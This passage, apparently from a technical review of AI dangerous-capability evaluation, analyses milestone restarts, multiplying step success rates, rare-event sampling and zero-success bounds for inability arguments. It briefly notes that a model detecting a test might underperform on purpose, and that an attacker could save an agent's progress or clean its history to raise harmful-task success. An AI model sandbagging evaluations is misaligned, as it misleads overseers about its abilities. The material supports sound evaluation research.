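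Højmark and colleagues saw golden solutions bias their results both upward and downward. A downward bias could arise if the expert organised the work in a way unfamiliar to the agent or used a method the agent would not have chosen. The gap can then be negative, with the agent doing better from its own work than from the expert's. Pan and colleagues found a hint of this on 619 tasks where the agent's code passed every earlier test but had not already solved the next task. The agents succeeded only from their own code 53 times and only from the developers' code 36 times, a difference that could be due to chance. A real negative gap would violate the transport assumption.

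Pakhomov and colleagues ran a separate version of their planning experiment to measure how much a revealed answer helps. A note giving only the correct value raised the agent's success by 11.7 points, while the full note, which also identified the mistake, raised it by 16.5 points. Most of the benefit apparently came from the answer. A prepared state that contains an answer could give a similar advantage even if the instructions contain no obvious hint.

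### Finding the right step and finishing it

A restart also spares the agent from working out what to do next, which may be where it fails in an unaided run.

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured when coding agents lose their chance of success. They took failed runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and restarted the agent from many points in each run. At each point, they restored the agent's own files and history, gave it the rest of its original budget, and counted how often it succeeded. For their main agent, based on Qwen3.6-27B, they restarted 47 failed runs an average of 331 times each.

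All 47 runs were on tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts, so a complete lack of domain competence can't explain the failures.

The largest drop in the chance of success usually came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first change to the code. In one run, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts from just before a search that led it to the wrong part of the program, and in none of 32 from just after. On close reading, the decisive step was usually the one at which the agent settled on a wrong diagnosis. The agent's action at that step often looked harmless, such as opening a file.

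A restart from a correct intermediate state would remove most of these failures, because it gives the agent the diagnosis. The agent would then look competent at writing the fix, and it may well be. But diagnosis takes both domain competence, to interpret the evidence, and good execution, to keep checking that interpretation as new evidence arrives. We can't tell which of the two was missing from the gap in performance between prepared states and states the agent reached itself.

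In 17 of the failed runs, a single step accounted for at least half of the drop in the chance of success. In the other 30, the chance fell over several steps. Even with hundreds of restarts, the method has trouble identifying the exact step. In simulations based on the measured results, it found the right one only 28% of the time.

Reading the logs is a poor substitute for restarts. Four language models tried to identify the first mistake in each of the 47 runs, and only 7 of their 188 answers fell on the step with the largest drop. They tended to flag a wrong idea when the agent wrote it down or acted on it. An evaluator who reads the same logs to decide whether an agent lacked knowledge or lost track may make the same error.

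The budget left at each restart also affects the result, and some of what looked like a loss of direction was a shortage of time. When Shen and colleagues repeated the test on ten runs with the full budget at every restart, the decisive step moved later in some of them. For a second, weaker agent, it moved later in all ten runs.

These bug fixes took the agent 61 actions on average, so a restart can still leave an agent with a long task. *ChainSWE* and Pan and colleagues treat a whole bug fix as one step in a series. An agent can start such a step from correct code and still lose track of the task before finishing. The later steps of AISI's 32-step cyber range are similarly long. If an agent fails one of them from a prepared state, it may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but be unable to keep working effectively for even that long.

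Success from a prepared state is therefore more informative than failure. If the agent passes, it has the skill for the step and can execute well enough to finish a task of that length. If it fails, evaluators could divide the step further or add hints, but each division also gives the agent more information about what to do next.

### A comparison that separates the causes better

Evaluators can learn more by varying the state and the history separately, with the same budget in every condition. For one milestone, they would need six kinds of trial:

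| Starting state | Full history | Cleaned history | No history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached by the agent | The agent simply continues | Its mistakes no longer appear | A fresh agent inherits its work |
| Prepared by evaluators | Its work has been repaired, but its past mistakes still appear | Both the work and the history are correct | The usual restart |

Every history must be true of the state it accompanies. For a prepared state, the full history should note everything the evaluators repaired. For a reached state, the cleaned history should leave out dead ends and wrong reasoning but still report any damage that remains. Evaluators should pad it with neutral text to the length of the full history, so that removing mistakes doesn't also shorten it. An agent with no history still needs a description of the task and its current situation, and this description should give the same amount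 of information in both states.

Suppose the second agent in the four-step example produces these invented results at the third step:

| Starting state | Full history | Cleaned history | No history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached by the agent | 47% | 70% | 75% |
| Prepared by evaluators | 60% | 90% | 95% |

The usual restart scores 48 points higher than simple continuation. Removing the mistakes from the history adds 23 points in the reached state and 30 in the prepared one. Removing the rest of the history adds another 5 in either state. Switching from the reached state to the prepared one adds 13 points with the full history and 20 once the mistakes are removed, whether or not the rest of the history is kept. Each factor's share of the difference depends on the order of the changes, but past mistakes are the largest cause for this agent.

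That would matter for an inability argument, because cleaning the history raises the agent's success at this step from 47% to 70% without a better model or any improvement to its earlier work. If an attacker's scaffold could do the same cleaning automatically, the agent's poor end-to-end score would be a weak reason to call it safe.

If instead only the prepared state helped, regardless of the history, evaluators would need to find out whether the agent's work was defective or the expert's state contained hints. To do so, they could add a third kind of starting state, taken from one of the agent's own successful runs. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes a related method, in which agents begin with the opening steps of an earlier successful or failed run. The software repeats each recorded action so that the results the agent sees match its present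 environment.

Restarting can itself affect the result, so the first cell of the table needs a check. An agent restored to its own state with its full history should succeed about as often as one that was never interrupted. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses a similar control when it tests whether a different action would have rescued a failed run. The control restarts the agent at the same point, repeats the original action, and lets the agent continue. Any recovery comes from chance or the restart, so the researchers subtract it from the apparent benefit of the new action.

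Restored copies of a saved state can match each other and still differ from the original run, so comparing them only with each other is not enough. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored copies of 24 saved states in an environment where tools sometimes failed at random. The copies of each state always behaved identically, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when failures were rare and in 20 when they were more common. They differed because the saved state left out the position of the random number generator. The final scores did not change in this test, which used a fixed program instead of a language model. An agent that reacts differently to a failed tool might be more affected.

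Evaluators should run two sets of trials, one giving every agent the budget that remained in the original run and the other giving every agent a full budget. If the gap between fresh and continuing agents disappears with the full budget, the continuing agent was mainly short of time. Comparing a fresh agent on a full budget with a continuing agent on the remaining budget could not show whether lack of time caused the gap.

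The six conditions need far more trials than evaluators usually run. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 70%, at the 5% significance level, requires about 93 independent trials per condition, or roughly 560 in total for one milestone at one budget. Those trials should also come from many different reached states, for the same reason that seven poor solutions were too few in the case from Højmark and colleagues.

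If a model always fails before a milestone, evaluators can fill in the top row of the table only by using states and histories from another model's runs, as Pakhomov and colleagues did in most of their trials. This tests how well the weaker model continues the other model's work, mistakes included. Evaluators can't tell how well it would continue its own work until it reaches the milestone itself.

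## Can step results be multiplied into a chance of finishing the task?

Evaluators who have a success rate for every step can multiply the rates to estimate the agent's chance of finishing the task. In the four-step example, the product was about 0.10. The method is most attractive when the agent never finishes, because a few hundred short trials can produce an estimate as low as 1 in 400 or 1 in 10,000. But it depends on three conditions, and real tasks often break at least one of them.

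### The formula and its conditions

Let M₁ to Mₙ stand for passing each of the n milestones. The chain rule of probability gives:

P(all n milestones) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | M₁, …, Mₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The rule holds for any events, so the steps don't have to be independent. But each factor must be conditional on passing all the earlier steps. The third factor, for example, is the success rate on step three among runs that passed steps one and two.

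The product equals the chance of finishing the task under these conditions:

- Every milestone is necessary, so no run can finish without passing all of them.
- The order is fixed, so an agent always attempts a milestone with exactly the earlier ones completed.
- The starting states represent those the agent would reach by itself, including its history and remaining budget.

Evaluators can easily break the last condition without noticing. Suppose an agent understands its instructions in half of its runs. It passes both steps of a task in those runs and neither step in the rest, so it finishes half the time. If evaluators test each step with fresh agents, they measure a success rate of one half for each step, and the product is only a quarter. The product is too low because an agent that has passed the first step must have understood the instructions, while a fresh agent starting at the second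 step may not have.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point with a coin toss that decides both steps, and adds a case in which the product is too high rather than too low. If the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, the product is still a quarter, but the agent never passes both. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use a similar example to show that average rates from prepared states aren't enough to set even an upper limit on the agent's chance of finishing. Their limits are valid only if the transport assumption holds for every possible history, not just on average.

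### Where golden solutions depart from subset simulation

Højmark and colleagues point out that the milestone method is closely related to subset simulation, which engineers use to estimate the chance of rare failures. Suppose floodwater rises above 10 metres in one storm in 100,000. Estimating that chance by simulating storms at random would take millions of simulations. An engineer can instead estimate how often the water passes 4 metres, how often water that has passed 4 metres goes on to pass 7, and how often water that has passed 7 metres goes on to pass 10. If the three stages are equally hard, each has a chance of about 1 in 46, which a few hundred simulations can estimate reasonably well.

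Floodwater has to pass 4 and 7 metres before it reaches 10, so it automatically meets the conditions on necessity and order. An agent may be able to skip milestones or reach them in a different order.

Subset simulation also takes more care over starting states. The simulations for the second stage begin from many different storms that have passed 4 metres, in proportion to how likely those storms are. Engineers usually generate them by making small random changes to storms they already have, a technique called Markov chain Monte Carlo. For an agent, the equivalent would be to average over all the states s in which it might have passed the first milestone:

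P(M₂ | M₁) = sum over s of P(s | M₁) × P(M₂ | s)

A golden solution replaces all the states an agent reaches before a step with one state chosen by an expert. For example, an agent might reach tidy states half the time, with a 60% success rate on the next step, and cluttered states the other half, with a 10% rate. The correct factor for that step is 35%, but a tidy golden solution gives 60%. The same error at three steps would make the product about five times too high.

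Højmark and colleagues stayed closer to subset simulation by restarting from the agent's own successful runs. They also carried over the number of messages the agent had left, so a restart did not give it extra messages.

### How multiplying reduces the variance

If an agent passes each of a task's two steps 1 time in 20, it finishes 1 run in 400. In 100 end-to-end runs, evaluators have a 78% chance of seeing no successes. If they see one, they will estimate a success rate of 1%, which is four times too high. Only about five runs reach the second step, so evaluators learn very little about that step.

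If they instead run 100 trials of each step, they will see about five successes at each, and the product will usually be somewhere near 1 in 400. It comes out as zero only about 1% of the time. The variances of the two estimates are:

end-to-end: 0.0025 × 0.9975 ÷ 100 ≈ 0.0000249

milestones: (0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 100)² − 0.0025² ≈ 0.0000026

Using milestones reduces the variance by a factor of about 9.5. The standard deviation falls from 0.50 to 0.16 percentage points, around a true rate of 0.25%.

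Højmark and colleagues prove that the product never has a higher variance than the end-to-end estimate when evaluators run as many trials of each milestone as they would run of the whole task, but extra milestones help less and less. If evaluators ran 100 trials of the whole 1-in-400 task, the standard deviation of their estimate would be 200% of the true rate. If they split the task into equally hard steps and ran 100 trials of each, it would be 65% with two steps, 38% with four, 30% with eight and 27% with sixteen.

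The milestone method's advantage is smaller if failed runs stop early, because 100 end-to-end runs then involve only about 105 attempts at a step, while the milestone method uses 200. With 190 end-to-end runs, which involve about as many attempts as the milestone trials, the difference in variance shrinks to a factor of five. In practice, an agent that is stuck on a step often keeps trying until its budget runs out, so an early failure may save little.

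A low variance means only that repeating the evaluation would probably give a similar estimate. If the conditions don't hold, more trials narrow the confidence interval but don't correct the error in the estimate.

### Ten tasks graded in two ways

Højmark and colleagues chose their ten harmless tasks so that each step depended on the one before. In the scavenger hunt, for example, the agent opened text files that each held a puzzle leading to the next file. GPT-4o attempted six of the tasks, and GPT-3.5 Turbo attempted the four easier ones.

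The researchers graded the same 100 end-to-end runs of each task in two ways. The strict rule required the agent to submit the correct value for every milestone in the right order, while the other rule counted only the final answer.

| Task (number of milestones) | Estimate from milestones | Upper end of 97.5% interval | All milestones passed in order | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
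| Agent script (2) | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Debugging program (2) | 36.4% | 45.2% | 30% | 40% |
| Marathon pace (2) | 17.6% | 23.2% | 20% | 25% |
| Collatz sequence (3) | 66.6% | 75.3% | 72% | 76% |
| Secret Santa (3) | 31.7% | 39.8% | 38% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt (5) | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
| Food sales (2) | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% |
| Fibonacci square (3) | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% |
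| Freon volume (2) | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |
| Double then double (8) | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% |

Under the strict rule, the multiplied estimates were good. Only one task, "Agent script", fell outside its interval, and its second milestone had only seven poor solutions to start from.

When only the final answer counted, the success rates on seven of the ten tasks fell outside their intervals, and the method underestimated the agent on all seven. On average, the agents got the right answer in 58% of runs, compared with an estimate of 44%. Two of the misses, 0.7 percentage points on the Collatz task and 1.8 on the marathon task, are small enough to be chance, since the end-to-end rates also come from just 100 runs per task. Sampling error can't explain the misses on the scavenger hunt and freon tasks. In each of these, 33 of the 100 runs reached the right answer without passing every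 milestone in order.

The experiment provides little evidence about rare successes, which are the reason for using the method. Nine of the ten tasks had success rates of at least 20%. On the only hard task, the estimate was ten times too low when scored by the strict rule and thirty times too low when scored by the final answer.

### Successes that the milestones miss

Multiplying the step success rates gives an agent's chance of finishing a task by passing every milestone in order. If the agent can also finish in some other way, its real chance of finishing is that product plus its chance of succeeding the other way. The product will then be too low even if the step success rates are perfectly accurate.

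Sometimes the agent can do the steps in a different order. One of Google DeepMind's self-proliferation tasks involved building a product, and its milestones listed signing up for an online service before installing web software, but an agent could install the software first.

An agent can also skip a step. In one of the ten harmless tasks, a question had only 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed the earlier work still had a 1 in 12 chance of guessing correctly. An agent may also use a method the evaluators did not expect. For one calculation, the researchers had written a milestone in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour.

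Finally, the agent may pass a milestone without the grader recording it. Some agents did not submit an intermediate result, or submitted it in the wrong format. Others correctly guessed what a long program would print without running it.

Some tasks do divide cleanly into steps. In another DeepMind task, the agent had to set up a Bitcoin wallet, with milestones for downloading the software, creating the wallet and generating an address. It is hard to think of another order for these steps or a way to skip one. "Double then double", in which the agent submitted 1 and then kept doubling it, was just as rigid, and the estimate of 95% for that task was almost exactly right.

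Most dangerous tasks are probably less orderly. An attacker who fails to get into one machine can try another, and a program's bugs can be fixed in more than one order. Even if evaluators set separate milestones for each route, they would leave out any route they had not thought of.

### Recent benchmarks err in both directions

Newer models have this problem too. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on simulated office systems that an agent controls by sending requests to other software. The agent might have to renew an expired login, correct a rejected request and then report a reading. The benchmark includes 241 separate subtasks and 226 chains of up to 20 subtasks in the same simulated system.

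Multiplying the success rates on the separate subtasks predicts that models will pass 41.4% of the 20-subtask chains, but they passed 74.4%. For GPT-5.5, the predicted rate was about 35% and the actual rate was 72.7%. With chains of only two subtasks, the predicted and actual rates agreed. The 74.4% excludes chains that no model passed, which the researchers had flagged as possibly unfair, but including them lowers the rate only to 61%.

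Wan and colleagues attribute the difference partly to real competence and partly to the grading. A chain's grader checks only the final result and the earlier results that later work depends on, so the agent can skip some subtasks. Successful runs on the 20-subtask chains typically used just 14 calls. Many of the 20 factors in the product therefore represented work the agent did not have to do.

*ChainSWE*, the benchmark of successive bugs in one codebase, shows the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. Multiplying GPT-5.5's success rates when it starts each bug from correct code gives a 32.7% chance of fixing all three bugs in a series. But when it worked from its own earlier changes, it fixed the third bug only 28.2% of the time, so it can't have fixed all three more often than that.

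Mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites repeated runs of one benchmark in which an agent that had departed from the standard sequence of actions was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it on the next action. But an agent that notices a mistake may recover. The paper therefore uses the product of independent step rates only as a baseline.

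When a task is a proxy for a harmful one, multiplying the step success rates may introduce two errors at once. Alternative routes make the product too low, and unusually good starting states make it too high. The errors may partly cancel, but evaluators can't tell which is larger without end-to-end successes for comparison. So when they argue that an agent is incapable of the harmful task, they can't treat the product as an upper limit on what it can do.

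### Turning an expert's choices into a probability

When a model fails a step in every attempt, the product is zero, which is a poor estimate if the model might complete the task one time in a thousand. In such cases, Google DeepMind fell back on expert best-of-N, a guided run in which an expert chose among the model's possible next actions. The researchers also used these choices to estimate how often the model would have succeeded alone.

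If the output the expert takes is the i-th of the N on the model's ranked list, the step receives a weight of:

1 ÷ (i × (i + 1))

The weights for the first four positions are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and 1/20, and all the weights add up to 1. The estimated chance of finishing the task is the product of the weights for all the steps. For example, if the expert picks the first output, then the third, then the first again, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2, or 1 in 48.

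The idea comes from information theory. An expert who has to choose the model's twelfth output gives the model more information than one who accepts its top suggestion, and the weight converts that amount into a probability.

The estimate halves at every step, even when the expert just accepts the model's top suggestion. After ten such steps, an agent that never fails would get an estimate of (1/2)^10, or about 1 in 1,000.

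Højmark and colleagues tried the method on the same ten tasks, with 16 outputs at each step and three guided runs per task. The estimates were too low on all ten. GPT-3.5 Turbo completed "Double then double" in 96% of its unaided runs, but the method estimated 0.4%, which is what eight first choices in a row would give. The estimates also didn't rank the tasks correctly. The freon task, which GPT-4o solved 91% of the time, received 0.2%, while "Agent script", which GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 3% of the time, received 0.8%.

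The researchers trace the error to the weights by comparing the method with importance sampling, a standard way to study rare events. An evaluator who uses importance sampling makes the event artificially common, then corrects each result by a ratio:

weight = probability under the original process ÷ probability under the altered process

If nearly every output at a step makes progress, the expert has barely changed the process, so the weight should be close to 1. But under expert best-of-N, the weight is never more than 1/2.

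The weights are much more accurate for hard steps. If the ranking were random and the number of outputs unlimited, the weight would average 0.0096 for a step where 1% of outputs make progress, very close to the correct 0.01. For a step where 90% make progress, it would average 0.47 instead of 0.9. Most of the error would therefore come from easy steps, and a long task can have hundreds of them.

No formula can recover the real success rate from the estimate alone. Højmark and colleagues imagine adding trivial steps, such as printing "hello world", to an easy task. Each added step halves the estimate but hardly changes the real success rate, so eventually the easy task has the same estimate as a very hard one.

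### Counting the outputs that make progress

The same researchers proposed a replacement called the expert completion ratio. The expert again reads several outputs at each step, but counts how many would make progress and then continues from the best. If 3 of 10 outputs make progress at the first step, 9 of 10 at the second and all 10 at the third, the estimate is 0.3 × 0.9 × 1, or 27%. Steps where every output makes progress no longer lower the estimate, because they multiply it by 1.

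In a small test with ten outputs per step and three guided runs per task, the new method estimated 98% for "Double then double". On eight of the ten tasks, its estimate was within 10 percentage points of the rate at which agents passed every milestone in order. It was much less accurate for final answers. It estimated 24% for the freon task, which GPT-4o solved 91% of the time, and 37% for the scavenger hunt, which GPT-4o solved 79% of the time.

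The method assumes that an agent never recovers from an output the expert rejects. Current agents often do recover, so this assumption would make the estimate too low. Continuing from the best output may make the estimate too high, since the agent alone would often have continued from a worse one. At ten outputs per step, an expert would have to judge 600 outputs in a run of 60 actions, and ten are still too few to measure a step at which only one in a hundred makes progress.

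### Methods that count every route

In 2024, Højmark and colleagues suggested that evaluators borrow more from the study of rare events, and named weighted ensemble sampling as a promising method. This method also uses intermediate progress but doesn't require every successful run to follow the same steps.

To apply this to an agent, suppose evaluators start 100 runs, each with a weight of 0.01. They pause the runs partway through and find that 5 have recognised a software flaw and 95 have not. They then continue with 50 copies of runs from the smaller group and 50 runs from the larger one. Each group's total weight stays the same, so each copy from the smaller group has a weight of 0.05 ÷ 50 = 0.001 and each run from the larger group has a weight of 0.95 ÷ 50 = 0.019.

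Suppose 10 of the 50 promising copies finish the task, and one run from the other group also finishes it by getting in without using the flaw. The estimate is 10 × 0.001 + 1 × 0.019, or 2.9%. The milestone method would have given 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%, because it doesn't count runs that get in another way.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to text and proves that the estimate is unbiased however the evaluator groups the partial outputs. A poorly chosen milestone would therefore waste computing time without shifting the average estimate, which removes the main fault seen in the ten-task experiment.

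A poor grouping can still make individual estimates useless. In their main test, Liu and colleagues estimated how often a small story-writing model would produce a toxic story, which happened about once in 80,000 attempts. The two best groupings needed about half as many samples as plain sampling, but grouping by the toxicity score alone was less efficient than plain sampling, and random grouping gave an estimate of zero in 91% of repeats. An estimate that is right on average but usually zero would be dangerous in an inability argument, because a developer who ran it once would probably conclude that the model could not do the task.

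*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes a form of importance sampling for language models. The method uses unsafe versions of a model, which produce harmful outputs more often, and then corrects for the change. It matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, went further and trained the altered model to produce the rare event. On one group of tests, with events rarer than 1 in 10 million, their method was on average over 800 times more efficient than plain sampling, even with training included.

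Importance sampling can also miss routes, because the altered model may become very good at producing the event by one route and neglect others. If the original model would often have used a neglected route, most estimates will be too low, and an occasional one will be much higher because its samples happen to include that route. Yang and colleagues limit this problem during training, but they acknowledge that an evaluator cannot prove from the samples seen that no routes are missing.

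Two further methods are closer to subset simulation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) divides the search for a rare output token into intermediate levels inside the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *SCARCE* (2026) uses a model's learned representations to define the intermediate events, so they don't need a hand-made measure of progress.

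These methods are not yet ready for evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Yang and colleagues were motivated by agents but tested text from GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Liu and colleagues tested models with up to about 8 billion parameters, and each sample was a single response. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as being at an early stage.

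Weighted ensemble sampling looks easier to adapt to agents than importance sampling because it uses the original model unchanged. Importance sampling needs the ratio of two models' probabilities for everything the agent writes, and over many thousands of tokens, small differences can multiply into very unstable weights. To use a weighted ensemble, evaluators would need to copy running agents in their complete states, and some runs would have to make progress. If 100 runs all stop at the same obstacle, evaluators have no promising run to copy. They can't use a golden solution instead, because nobody knows how much weight to give it.

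## What does a record with no successes rule out?

If an agent fails every trial at every milestone, multiplying its step success rates gives an estimated zero chance of finishing the task. The true chance may still be above zero, because an agent that passes a step once in a hundred tries will fail ten trials in a row 90% of the time. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call a record with no successes a clean sheet, and ask how much risk remains when the agent then makes many attempts. The answer depends heavily on how much progress the agent loses each time it fails, which the trials don't measure.

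### From failures to an upper limit

Suppose an agent passes a step with probability p, and one trial has no effect on the next. Its chance of failing all of N trials is (1 − p)^N. This chance shrinks as p rises, so evaluators can find the value of p at which a clean sheet would happen only 2.5% of the time:

upper limit on p = 1 − 0.025^(1/N)

If an agent fails a step in all ten trials, the 97.5% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 0.31. At that confidence level, ten failures can't rule out that the agent passes the step 30% of the time.

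Engineers use the same formula for safety software. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) describes tests of the computer system that protects the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Testers put the system through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim, at 99% confidence, that it would fail in at most 1 in 1,000. In a harmful-task proxy the dangerous event is a success rather than a failure, but the arithmetic is the same.

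A record with no successes is weak evidence about rare events. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a test with 520 prompts. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model's rate of harmful answers is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. If all 520 answers are harmless, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%. But if the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it falls only to 44%.

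A record with no successes rules out more when evaluators test each step separately. An agent that passes each of four steps 10% of the time completes about 1 in 10,000 end-to-end runs. It would fail all of forty such runs 99.6% of the time, so that record would be almost no evidence that an agent lacks this level of ability. If evaluators instead ran ten trials of each step, the same agent would fail all forty trials only 1.5% of the time.

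### Where 0.088 comes from

The record that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalyse has four milestones with ten failures at each. If the agent's success rates are p₁ to p₄, the chance of this record is:

(1 − p₁)^10 × (1 − p₂)^10 × (1 − p₃)^10 × (1 − p₄)^10

Any set of rates that makes this at least 2.5% remains possible. The agent could have a 31% success rate at one step, but only if it never passes the other three, in which case it can't finish the task. The set that gives the best chance of passing all four steps in a row has equal rates:

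(1 − p)^40 = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/40) ≈ 0.088

An agent with these rates would pass all four steps in a row with probability 0.088^4, or about 1 in 16,600. That is a fairly strong limit for forty short trials, but it applies only to a single pass through the task.

### What a failure costs the agent

Someone who wants an agent to complete a harmful task can let it try again after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the whole series of attempts a campaign, and count each try at one milestone as an attempt. They compare two extreme rules for what happens after a failure:

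- With full reset, every failure sends the agent back to the beginning. An intruder might face this rule if defenders detect each mistake, remove the intruder and close the way in.
- With progress kept, the agent stays at the milestone it has reached and tries again. An agent that is writing a program usually keeps the parts that already work.

For a task with k steps, a success rate p at each step and B attempts, the chance of finishing is approximately:

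full reset: B × p^k

progress kept: (B × p)^k ÷ k!

Here k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1, so 4! is 24. The approximations work when finishing is unlikely. With progress kept, even one success in the whole campaign must be unlikely, so B × p must be small.

With full reset, the agent needs k successes in a row. Such a run could begin at almost any of the B attempts, and each possible run has probability p^k. With progress kept, the agent needs k successes in total, with any number of failures between them. There are about B^k ÷ k! ways to place those successes among the B attempts, far more than the roughly B places where an unbroken run could begin.

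Take a task with four steps, a success rate of 0.001 at each, and 100 attempts:

full reset: 100 × 0.001^4 = 0.0000000001, or 1 in 10 billion

progress kept: (100 × 0.001)^4 ÷ 24 ≈ 0.000004, or about 4 in a million

The agent is equally skilled in both cases, but it is about 40,000 times more likely to finish if it keeps its progress. The gap also widens with more attempts, because doubling their number doubles the risk with full reset but multiplies it by 16 when the agent keeps its progress.

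### Forty failures, two guarantees

In the published record, both Gemini 1.0 models failed every milestone of Google DeepMind's "Implement paper" task. Phuong and colleagues reported that the chance of success in one complete trial was below 1 in 2,700. Their Bayesian method started by treating every possible success rate as equally likely. They made no claim about repeated attempts.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask how long a campaign the same forty failures could cover if the chance of finishing must be at most 1%. They use a confidence level of 97.5%, which means that if the agent's true risk were above 1%, it would have had at most a 2.5% chance of failing all forty times and so being cleared. It doesn't mean that the agent is safe with probability 97.5%.

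| What happens after a failure | Longest campaign the record covers |
|---|---|
| The agent returns to the beginning | 185 attempts |
| The agent keeps its progress | 10 attempts |

A short calculation gives a figure close to 185. An unbroken run of four successes can't begin in the last three attempts, so a campaign of B attempts has B − 3 possible starting points, and the chance of finishing is at most (B − 3) × 0.088^4. With the unrounded value in place of 0.088, this stays below 1% up to 169 attempts. The limit is cautious because it counts starting points that the agent can't use. An agent that passes the first step and fails the second has spent two attempts but had only one chance to begin a successful run. An exhaustive computer search over the success rates consistent with the record raised the figure to 185.

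If an agent keeps its progress between attempts and has an 8.8% chance of passing each step, it has about a 0.8% chance of getting the four successes it needs to finish within 10 attempts. With 11 attempts, its chance is about 1.2%, which is over the limit. A campaign of 10 attempts therefore allows it only six failures. If it could keep its progress for 185 attempts, it would almost certainly finish.

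The figure of 10 seems more realistic for this task, because an agent implementing a paper would presumably keep its finished code when a later step went wrong.

Each step the agent tries counts as one of the 185 attempts, so the record covers only 166 complete trials, each lasting until the agent fails or finishes. The chance of at least one success in n independent trials is 1 − (1 − q)^n, where q is the chance of success in one. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this formula to define the quantity it tries to predict from small samples. If q is 1 in 16,600, the chance of at least one success in 166 trials is just under 1%.

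### How many failures would be enough?

Running more trials improves the guarantee much faster with full reset. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues varied the number of failures at each milestone, using the simpler calculation for full reset:

| Failures at each of four milestones | Attempts covered with full reset | Attempts covered with progress kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
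| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Doubling the number of trials roughly halves the upper limit on each step's success rate. With full reset, the chance of four successes in a row then falls by a factor of about 16, so the agent can make many more attempts before it reaches the 1% limit. If the agent keeps its progress, halving the success rate only doubles, approximately, the number of attempts it needs.

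The difference is much larger when attackers are persistent and the limit is strict. Suppose a developer wants to show that an agent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a four-step task within a million attempts. The developer would need about 1,200 failures if each failure sends the agent back to the start, but about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress.

Many real tasks fall between the two extremes because the agent can save its progress at some points but not at others. Suppose a failure in any of the first three steps sends the agent back to the beginning, but after passing them it can retry the fourth any number of times. In a long enough campaign, an agent that passes the third step will almost certainly pass the fourth, so evaluators should concentrate their trials on the first three. If the same retry rule applies to every step, the most efficient plan for a strict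 risk limit is to divide the trials about equally among the steps, as DeepMind did.

### Assumptions the trials don't check

All these guarantees depend on the transport assumption. The limit of 0.088 comes from prepared states, so it applies to a real campaign only if the agent's chance of success never exceeds 0.088, whatever it has done before.

Even a moderate violation matters because the error compounds across steps. If the agent were twice as likely to pass each step in real use, its chance of passing four in a row would be 16 times higher. The simple full-reset calculation would then cover 13 attempts instead of 169.

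In the programming benchmarks, agents usually did worse when they continued from their own work, so the assumption may hold on average. That isn't enough, because an agent that keeps notes on its failures may do better on its twentieth attempt than on its first, and every trial in the evaluation began afresh. The Sizewell B tests avoided this problem because operators normally reset the protection system after a shutdown, so its software always starts from the same state, whereas an agent in the middle of a long campaign has no standard state.

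The guarantees also require every successful campaign to pass through the same milestones in the same order. Højmark and colleagues found that agents often reached a correct final answer without following that order, even on tasks chosen for their strict sequence. A record with no successes at the milestones doesn't limit the chance of success by a route that leaves them out. If an agent had a 2% chance per try of finishing by such a route, it would succeed at least once in ten tries about 18% of the time, however often it had failed at the milestones.

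Finally, the attempts must not share a hidden cause, as they did for the agent that understood its instructions in only half its runs. In Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' two-step example, all attempts succeed in a fraction r of campaigns, and all fail in the rest. The outcome might depend on whether the attacker's opening prompt gets past the model's refusals.

Multiplying the success rates of the two steps gives r × r, but the agent's real chance of finishing is r. If r is 1%, evaluators will report a chance of 1 in 10,000 when the real chance is 1 in 100.

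Testing the steps separately can lose all its benefit if they fail for the same reason. Bishop and Povyakalo developed a limit for software components that may fail this way. If we apply it to the forty failures, treating each step as a component, the agent could still have about a 9% chance of finishing. Forty failed end-to-end runs would give the same limit, which is roughly 1,500 times higher than the 1 in 16,600 we get by multiplying.

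Failures can also share a cause in the evaluation. If one badly written instruction makes the agent fail every trial, forty failures provide little more evidence than one. The same is true if a model detects that it is being tested and follows a single policy of underperforming. Kaur argues that the evidence from any number of trials is then limited to what that one policy can reveal about the model.

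### When a person saves the agent's progress

A developer's argument that a harmful task has full reset, because the agent loses its work whenever it fails, may hold only for the agent's usual scaffold. A person could change the scaffold to save the agent's files and running programs after each success and restore them after each failure. Evaluators use the same technique when they restart an agent from an intermediate state.

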